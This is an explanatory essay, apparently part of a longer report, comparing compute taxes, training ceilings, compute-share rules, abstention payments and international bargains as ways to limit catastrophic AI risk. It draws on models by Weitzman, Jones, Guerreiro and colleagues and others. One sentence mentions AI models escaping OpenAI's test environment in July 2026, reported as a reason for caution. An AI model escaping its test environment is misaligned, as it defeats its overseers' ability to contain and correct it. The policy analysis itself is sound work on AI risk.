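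The best level of spending is far higher in Jones's main example. He assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction over ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, even though Jones gave no weight to future generations.

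In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend on safety was zero. It is also zero in the main example if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, because even the first dollar then costs more than it gains. So Jones's answer is about as sensitive to the probability as a Pigouvian tax is.

According to Gilson (2026), Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is over six times OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026, so a tax on training could cover only a small part of it. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used for AI, to fund safety research, but he doesn't work out a rate.

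Jones's figures only support spending that reduces risk. The $24 billion spent on abstention payments in the earlier example is small compared with $310 billion, but paying developer D, which had no plan to train, reduces no risk. Shulman and Thornley also argue, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Their argument supports a large safety budget but doesn't settle whether any of it should go to developers.

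### Weitzman's comparison of prices and limits

If officials knew what every training run was worth to its developer and how much harm it did, a tax and a legal limit could produce the same result. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which works better when officials misjudge what an activity is worth to companies.

Suppose a developer is choosing the size of a training run, measured in units of 10^26 FLOP. Officials believe the profit from making the run slightly larger is $500 million per unit at first and falls by $100 million with each unit. They want the developer to stop at three units, so they can either tax each unit at $200 million or ban runs larger than three units. If the officials are right about the profits, either policy leads to a three-unit run.

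If the extra profit actually starts at $700 million, the limit still holds the developer to three units, but under the tax it trains with five. If every unit does $200 million of harm, five is the right size, and the limit costs society $200 million. But if the model could cause a catastrophe once it is trained with four units, with an expected harm of $8 billion, the tax allows that harm in exchange for $600 million in extra profit.

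When harm rises more steadily, Weitzman's result is:

advantage of the tax = (average squared error ÷ 2k²) × (k − h)

The error is the officials' mistake about the extra profit, k is how much that profit falls with each unit, and h is how much the extra harm rises with each unit. In the example with constant harm, the error is 200, k is 100 and h is zero, giving the $200 million advantage. If h is larger than k, the limit does better. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) explain why in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. When companies' marginal costs are fairly flat, a small mistake in the price leads to a large mistake in the quantity.

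A sudden threshold is the extreme case of steeply rising harm, so it favours a limit over a tax. A tax could match the limit if its rate became unaffordable just before four units, but it would then effectively be a ban.

The case for a limit is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between one unit and eleven. Each unit above the first then has a one-in-ten chance of crossing it, which adds $800 million of expected harm. Because each unit adds the same expected harm, a constant price works well again. A tax of $800 million on each unit above the first would keep this developer at one unit.

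In Weitzman's analysis, doubt about the size of the harm doesn't favour either a tax or a limit, because officials who misjudge the harm will set either one at the wrong level. A limit has an advantage if the most profitable runs are also the most dangerous, because under a tax developers would expand most where expansion did the most harm.

Like a tax, a payment for each FLOP below a baseline leaves a developer free to train if it finds its run unexpectedly profitable, though it gives up the payment. A contract to keep runs below a certain size works more like a legal limit if the penalty for breaking it is high enough.

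### MIRI's proposed ceiling on training

Scher and colleagues want a legal limit because they think no developer should be able to buy permission to risk human extinction. They fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, and consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, sets rules based on the size of a training run.

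| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing and may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of the threshold in the earlier tax example, and slightly below what some near-frontier models used in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute makes a training run dangerous. Setting the ceiling too high could allow a catastrophe, a worse outcome than losing some useful models because it was set too low.

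They set a separate limit on further training because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments can't withdraw them, but governments could still prevent major further training on them.

Scher and colleagues compare the ceiling to a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a ban on "dangerous" models would. To enforce the ceiling, governments would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week for a training run of 10^22 FLOP, so a run of 10^24 would take them nearly two years.

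Better methods would weaken this ceiling too. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more powerful general AI and allow only approved techniques in monitored runs. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A government using a tax could raise the rate as methods improved, but even a high rate per FLOP would not stop a dangerous run that needed very little compute.

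The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues concede that it would sacrifice beneficial uses of AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous, but someone who put the risk of extinction at one in a million would consider them far too great.

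### AI Futures Project's limits on shares and risk

AI Futures Project suggests that a company use 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves only 5 percent for making models more capable. These shares do not limit the size of a training run. AI Futures Project regards a full pause, with all compute serving customers, as a stopgap.

Companies would have to publish their safety research so that they gained little by disguising other work as safety. A company that used its safety compute to improve its products would pay the full cost while its competitors shared the results. AI Futures Project would start by reserving around 5 percent of compute for safety and raise that share if the rule worked. In its forecasts, it still assumes that the published research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

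Capping the share of its compute that a company can use for training and experiments avoids having to decide where one run ends and another begins, but it doesn't prevent large runs. Five percent of OpenAI's $50 billion commitment is $2.5 billion, about five times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. OpenAI could use most of its allowance on one huge run, although that would leave little for experiments. If a company's total compute grew twentyfold, its 5 percent would equal all the compute it had before.

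AI Futures Project also says that a constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when AI systems are speeding up AI research and mistakes are more dangerous. Another of its options would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. That rule slows development more when progress is fast.

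AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk itself the ideal option, if governments could carry it out well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible disaster, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 percent a month. A company could then advance further by using safer but less efficient methods, which neither a FLOP tax nor a FLOP ceiling rewards.

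A legal limit on risk can be far more permissive than a tax on it. If the disaster killed everyone, the earlier formula would charge a company $800 trillion for a month with a 1 percent risk. AI Futures Project calls a 1 percent risk enormously high in one sense, but thinks that keeping risk even that low might be extremely hard while the United States stays ahead of China.

The assessors would also face the same uncertainty as officials setting a tax, and companies would press them for lower estimates. AI Futures Project warns that a government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are harder to abuse because every company has to meet the same numbers.

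### What limits lose

A fixed ceiling applies to every training run, whatever its value. Developer C's run, from the earlier example, would earn $12 billion and cause $8 billion in expected harm, so banning it would cost society $4 billion. A tax or a tradable permit would let C go ahead. With so few frontier developers, officials could instead review each large run, though they would depend heavily on what the companies told them.

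A ceiling also gives developers no reason to stay far below it. Under MIRI's plan, an approved run of 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP would be legal and a slightly larger one would not. A tax without a threshold rewards every reduction in compute and raises revenue, while a ban raises only fines.

If large runs turn out to be safe, a tax will have moved money from developers to the public, while a ban will have deprived everyone of the models. If they turn out to be very dangerous, a tax that was too low may have allowed a disaster that raising it later can't undo. A government could reduce both problems by banning runs above the size where a catastrophe seems plausible and taxing smaller ones, though it would then have to choose a ceiling as well as a tax rate.

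### Two economic models of taxes and restrictions

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly different industries should adopt a powerful technology that might prove harmful. Society learns about the risk over time, so adoption should be gradual and usually speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

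Companies that don't bear all the damage from a technology make inefficient choices about adopting it. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a rule applied equally to every industry helps but generally doesn't produce the best result. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they think a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular industries might do best. A compute tax is uniform, since a developer pays the same whether its model ends up in video games or power stations. Their analysis concerns use rather than training, so it supports adding rules about use to a compute tax more clearly than it supports a ceiling on FLOP.

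Guerreiro and colleagues compare taxes and restrictions more directly. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or test it first on a limited number of users. Nobody knows how harmful the system is, and the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

A tax equal to the damage that later occurs works if the regulator and the developer hold the same beliefs. An optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. A tax based on the regulator's own forecast avoids that mistake, but it must still account for the harm the developer expects to suffer and the benefit the developer expects from the test. The regulator can't observe those beliefs, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they were if they expected that to lower their tax.

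The best policy in the model is to cap the number of test users, look at the results, and then approve or forbid wider release. The cap is:

test users = K × (a × L × N ÷ K)^(1 ÷ (1 − a)), up to a maximum of K

In this example, the population N is 300 million, and K, the number of users needed to learn the risk for certain, is 3 million. The chance of learning depends on the size of the test through a, which must be below 1 and is set at 0.5. L, the value of the information divided by the cost of exposing one more user, is 0.01. With these values, the regulator should cap the test at 750,000 users, which gives an even chance of learning the risk. A developer that thought L was 0.02 would want to test on 3 million. The cap stops both that developer and one that agrees with the regulator at 750,000, so the regulator doesn't need to know what either believes.

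Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of this kind of test. This shows that limited releases are practical, but because Anthropic's decision was voluntary, it doesn't show that every developer would make the same choice.

In the model, taxes fail only at the testing stage, when the regulator is trying to get the right amount of testing from developers who differ in how optimistic they are. A simple tax works well after the test. The regulator charges nothing if the system is worth releasing and takes all the revenue if it isn't. The result also depends on measuring success by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, the cap will enforce its mistake.

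Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability, which makes companies pay after harm occurs, does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that liability can work well when developers know much more about the risks than the regulator does and disagree little with it. But they find that liability fails when the damage exceeds what a company can pay, as it would in a catastrophe.

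Applying the two-stage policy to training would mean allowing a run up to a certain size, testing the partly trained model, and then deciding whether the developer may continue. This would be safe only if both the early stage and the tests were safe. The models that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 are a reason for caution.

Guerreiro and colleagues add that a regulator could get the same result as their cap by subsidizing only developers that choose exactly the right amount of testing. A government could similarly pay developers to stop at each stage and wait for approval. The payment would have to be large enough to persuade the most optimistic developer, and because the regulator couldn't tell developers apart, it would have to offer them all the same amount.

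## How rival developers and other countries change the comparison

A payment large enough to stop one developer may be too small once its rivals have agreed to stop. With fewer new models on sale, a developer that still trains has more customers and can charge more. The earlier example with four developers left out this effect by giving every run a fixed value.

### Two developers in a race

Suppose developers X and Y each plan a large run. If both train, they share the market and each run is worth $6 billion. If only one trains, its run is worth $10 billion and the other developer earns nothing.

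The government offers each of them $8 billion to stop. X accepts if it expects Y to train, because X's own run would then be worth only $6 billion. X refuses if it expects Y to accept, because it can earn $10 billion by training alone. The offer therefore stops only one run. The developer that refuses ends up $2 billion ahead of the one that accepts, so each has a reason to refuse and hope that the other accepts.

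With separate offers, the government has to pay X and Y $10 billion each, or $20 billion in all, to stop both. It could save money by approaching them in turn. Y would accept a little over $6 billion if it believed that officials would otherwise drop the whole programme. X would then face no competition and would want $10 billion. The total would be a little over $16 billion, but Y might prefer to wait and be approached last.

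A joint contract that binds neither developer unless both sign is cheaper. If X refuses, Y is free to train, and X is back in a race worth $6 billion to it. Paying each developer slightly more than $6 billion is therefore enough, or about $12 billion in all. Signing is also safe for X, because the contract lapses if Y doesn't sign.

A tax has to reach $10 billion per run to deter both developers. At $8 billion, each would lose $2 billion if both trained, but one training alone would still make $2 billion after tax. Officials who looked only at current profits would set the rate too low, because neither developer expects to earn more than $6 billion in the existing race.

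| Instrument | Amount needed to stop both runs | Cost to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate offers | $10 billion each | $20 billion |
| Joint contract | $6 billion each | $12 billion |
| Tax | $10 billion per run | Nothing |

Whether both runs should be stopped depends on how much harm each is expected to do. If each run does $8 billion of expected harm, two runs do $16 billion of harm and earn $12 billion in total, while a single run does $8 billion of harm and earns $10 billion. The best result on these figures is one run, which an $8 billion tax on each run would achieve, while the joint contract stops both. If each run does $12 billion of expected harm, neither should go ahead, and a $12 billion tax on each stops both.

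The joint contract also gives every developer a veto. If officials think the two runs would do $24 billion of harm, X can guess that they would pay far more than $12 billion for a deal, and it can demand most of the difference. Officials can refuse to bargain, but X will believe them only if it thinks they would let both runs go ahead. A third developer with a run worth $500 million could block the contract as easily as the leader could. If officials let the contract take effect without the third developer, that developer would train with no competition.

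A government can avoid the veto by combining a tax with payments. A developer deciding whether to train alone compares the $10 billion it would gain with the tax it would pay plus the offer it would give up, so only the sum matters. With a $4 billion tax on training, separate offers of $6 billion each stop both runs. Taxpayers pay about $12 billion, as under the joint contract, and neither developer gains by holding out.

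### Buyers who fear one another

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for them but worried about who else might get them. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) reports that the United States gave Ukraine $350 million in economic aid in 1994, another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons, and a further $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt. By one estimate, keeping the arsenal working would have cost Ukraine more than $5 billion a year, so it had more to gain from giving up the missiles than from keeping them.

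Jehiel and colleagues model a seller with one object and several buyers, each of whom loses something if a rival gets it. The seller warns that if a buyer refuses to take part, the object will go to the rival that buyer fears most. When the buyers fear one another enough, the seller earns the most by keeping the object and charging each of them for doing so. Suppose there are two buyers, the object is worth $4 billion to either, and each would lose $7 billion if the other had it. The seller could get up to $11 billion by selling to one buyer, but $14 billion by keeping the object and collecting $7 billion from each.

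The joint contract relies on the same insight, that whoever designs a deal also decides what happens to those who refuse it. A developer that refuses the joint contract has to race its rival, instead of training alone as it could after refusing a separate offer. A government could make refusal even less attractive by promising to lend chips to the rival of any developer that refused. If that cut the value of the refuser's run to $3 billion, each developer would sign for $3 billion. But carrying out the threat would speed up the training that the government fears, so developers might not believe it and refuse anyway. The model assumes that the seller can always commit to its threats.

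The seller in the model also owns the object. If the public held the right to train and the government had one licence to sell, the government could be in Ukraine's position. Suppose the licence is worth $10 billion and each of six developers would lose $3 billion of existing sales if a rival bought it. The government could sell the licence for $13 billion, or keep it and collect $18 billion from the six developers, who would then be paying for the pause themselves. Their customers would have reason to complain, since this would look a lot like deals in which drug makers paid to keep generic copies off the market.

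### When dearer compute makes a race safer

A compute tax also changes how carefully developers race. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and divide it between making their systems perform better and making them safer. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a fixed prize. If anyone causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss. Two formulas describe what the compute achieves:

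performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. θ, the most important number, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

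If the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α ÷ β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a tax leads a developer to halve its compute for both purposes. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise from 4:1 to about 5.7:1, or 85 percent, because making the system less capable reduces the risk more than the lost safety work increases it. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall to about 3.4:1, or 77 percent, because the weaker system does too little to offset the lost safety work.

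Nobody knows the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is much less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. They cite work by Bai and colleagues, in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, as a possible case where cheaper compute would make AI safer. Exempting safety research from the tax would reduce the risk of the tax backfiring, if auditors could tell which research qualified.

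The model also covers subsidies that make compute cheaper for one developer. A large enough subsidy brings the risk of disaster close to zero, because the other developers can't compete and the favoured one stops worrying about them and spends its cheap compute on safety. A small subsidy can make things worse, because the race continues and the favoured developer uses some of the savings to go faster. When safety and performance conflict strongly, halving the price of compute for one developer is worse than no subsidy.

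Subsidising the developer that fears a disaster more can push its less careful rival to cut corners to keep up. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising the less careful developer was safer, because the more careful one would not cut corners to catch up.

They checked these results by computer for many combinations of numbers but did not prove them in general. Developers can't enter or leave the race in the model, so the model doesn't directly cover paying someone to abstain. But it suggests that the $8 billion offer that stopped only one of two developers could have a benefit, because the remaining developer has no rival to beat and can be more careful. That developer may still not take more care if it wants a more capable system for its own sake. Jensen and colleagues note that their result on large subsidies depends on the prize being fixed.

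### How large a charge the race requires

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* implies that a tax equal to the harm done to others may be too low. In this model, two players decide when to deploy a very powerful AI system, and the winner takes everything. Let V be the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the chance that the system is safe, and D what each player loses in a disaster. Then:

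value of deploying first = π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

value of letting the rival deploy = −(1 − π) × D

The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels. A player deploys whenever π × V is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose π is 90 percent, I is $1 billion and D is $100 billion. Each player will deploy for any prize above $1.1 billion. If it counted its own expected loss of $10 billion, it would need a prize of $12.2 billion to break even. If the rival's loss is counted as well, deployment is worthwhile only for a prize of at least $23.3 billion.

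The tax in this race has to be $20 billion, to cover the expected losses of both players. A Pigouvian tax would normally cover only the rival's expected loss of $10 billion, since the player already bears the other $10 billion. But here the player's own loss doesn't deter it, because it expects to face the same danger if its rival deploys.

Instead of a tax, the model requires the player to pay a deposit before deploying, which it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The required deposit is 2 × D, or $200 billion in the example. This is ten times the tax because the formula assumes the player forfeits the deposit only if the system is unsafe. If the player always forfeited it for deploying without a certificate, $20 billion would be enough. If D is the cost of global ruin, nobody could post twice that amount. A smaller deposit still discourages some deployments,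 but a player that expects to dominate the world may be willing to lose it.

Players who think they are safer than their rivals are even harder to deter. If X thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and Y's has only 80 percent, it expects to lose $10 billion less by deploying first, so fear of disaster gives it a reason to race. To get X alone to stop, a government would have to cover that $10 billion as well as the lost prize. A joint contract avoids this extra cost because Y stops too. Both players also escape the danger while the contract lasts, so they might sign for less than their runs are worth.

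These results depend on the assumptions that the race has already begun and that the loser gets almost nothing. The paper contrasts its model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide beforehand whether to race. In that model, players can keep holding back if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of going first. If their model is closer to the truth, a much smaller charge might work, as might a temporary payment that gives both sides time to agree.

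### When training moves abroad

Suppose that X is American and Y is in a country that American law doesn't reach. A US tax or payment above $6 billion stops X, and either one raises the value of Y's run from $6 billion to $10 billion. If Y had been undecided, the American policy might lead it to train, which would be leakage even though no company had moved.

American developers could also leave. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that banks accept supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that found supervision intolerable, he writes, could "relocate, distribute, or open-source". He gives no figures on how likely any of this is. A developer that moved would need hundreds of thousands of chips and enough electricity in its new country, so a move is more plausible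 within five years than within six months. Renting capacity abroad would be quicker, if enough were available.

Congress could reduce the incentive to move training abroad by taxing American companies wherever they train. It could also charge any developer that sells a model in the United States for the compute used to make it. This charge would reach foreign companies with American customers, but not a foreign military laboratory or a foreign company that sells only at home. Officials would also have to trust foreign records of how much compute each run used.

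A payment gives a developer no reason to leave the country, and the contract can forbid it to train anywhere in the world. However, a foreign developer might open an American office to qualify for payment, unless the government used a closed list of recipients. Researchers at a company that has paused training could also take jobs with a foreign rival.

Koonin also objects that nobody can see AI training from outside. A data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and he thinks a bedroom or a bunker could serve as a laboratory. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on a rented cluster. With an illustrative 15 trillion tokens of training data, that run would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or a sixteenth of 10^26. A frontier run needs far more chips than anyone could fit in a bedroom. The objection is more serious for smaller runs,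 which will matter more as training methods improve.

### Paying other countries

The United States can't tax a laboratory run by the Chinese government, but it could offer China something in return for restraint. Koonin doubts that any broad agreement would last, because countries keep promises only when doing so requires little sacrifice. That is partly an argument for payment, since a country that would lose money or trade by breaking its promise has a reason to keep it. But Koonin also expects AI to bring military power, and a government might not give that up for anything another country could offer.

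Countries have accepted such deals over weapons. Besides Ukraine, Jehiel and colleagues mention China, which agreed not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries. The United States then agreed to lift an embargo on satellite exports. Under civil nuclear agreements, the United States has shared technology with countries that promised not to make nuclear fuel, a process that can bring a state close to having a bomb. The United Arab Emirates accepted these terms in 2009 and Taiwan later, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. China would be a much harder case, because neither the Emirates nor Taiwan was a leading nuclear power giving up its main programme.

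Ukraine's later history would worry any country considering a similar bargain. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, but seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A government asked to give up a source of power will want more than money and a promise, whether or not keeping the missiles would have prevented these attacks.

Offers of payment can also reward countries for keeping their intentions unclear. In *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, Benson and Wen (2010) study why states sometimes keep it unclear whether they are developing weapons, and why their opponents offer inducements instead of attacking. A country that might be planning a huge training run could be in a similar position, and inspectors would find the run harder to confirm than a uranium plant.

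Jehiel and colleagues find it hard to imagine a credible agreement in which the United States pays potential buyers of nuclear material not to buy it. There could be many buyers, and each could take the money and buy in secret. Paying the one seller was more practical. In AI, the closest equivalent to that seller is a chipmaker. Keeping chips from foreign developers might be easier than paying every foreign developer not to use them, though a country with its own chip factories would be less affected.

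Sharing the benefits may work better than cash. Jensen and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and Trager in which the leader in a race gives some technology to a country that is behind, in return for that country dropping out. The leader gains from this only if the other country isn't too close behind. But that country could later use the technology to rejoin the race.

The winner could instead promise the loser part of its profits. In the earlier example with a $100 billion loss, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* implies that the loser would need about 48 percent of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too early. But a country that had just gained overwhelming power might not keep such a promise, and the loser could hardly force it to.

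### Would American restraint give China the lead?

Koonin thinks slowing Western developers without slowing everyone else equally is "strategic abdication". He expects other countries to build capable AI whatever the United States does, so he would rather have the leading developers answer to democratic governments. He favors transparency rules without a deliberate slowdown.

AI Futures Project replies that restraint in the United States would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new American methods to copy or steal. The group puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Taking a year to close that gap would mean China was progressing at one-third to two-thirds of its present speed. This is an untested judgement by a group that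 favours slowing down.

Theft could make a race less useful to the United States than Koonin assumes. AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out a major power's spies. If those companies race to build a superhuman system, China may soon have a copy. A pause could leave the United States with a larger lead when such systems arrive, if companies use it to improve their security. A government could require those improvements in an abstention contract or reward them with a lower tax rate.

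The two sides disagree less about a long halt by the United States alone. AI Futures Project thinks this could gain at most a year or so, after which American developers would have to speed up again. An international agreement could gain years or even decades. It might begin with China choosing to slow down too, or with a formal deal like the one MIRI has drafted.

The choice between a tax and a payment depends partly on whether the government may want developers to speed up again. Congress or an agency could cut a tax quickly if China came close to catching up, but investors who expected a high tax might have stopped building data centres in the meantime. A payment keeps developers in business with their chips and staff in place, which helps if the government may need to restart training but is a drawback if it wants a lasting halt. The contract would have to let the government end the pause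 early. It would also need a clear test of how far China had advanced, because the paused companies would have an incentive to exaggerate the threat once training looked more profitable than the payment.

Readiness to resume training is more dangerous under a long international agreement. AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could pile up during the agreement, so development could be extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Each side would therefore watch the other for signs of a restart. A country being paid to hold back could also threaten to leave whenever it wanted a larger payment, and the more chips it had stored, the stronger its threat would be.
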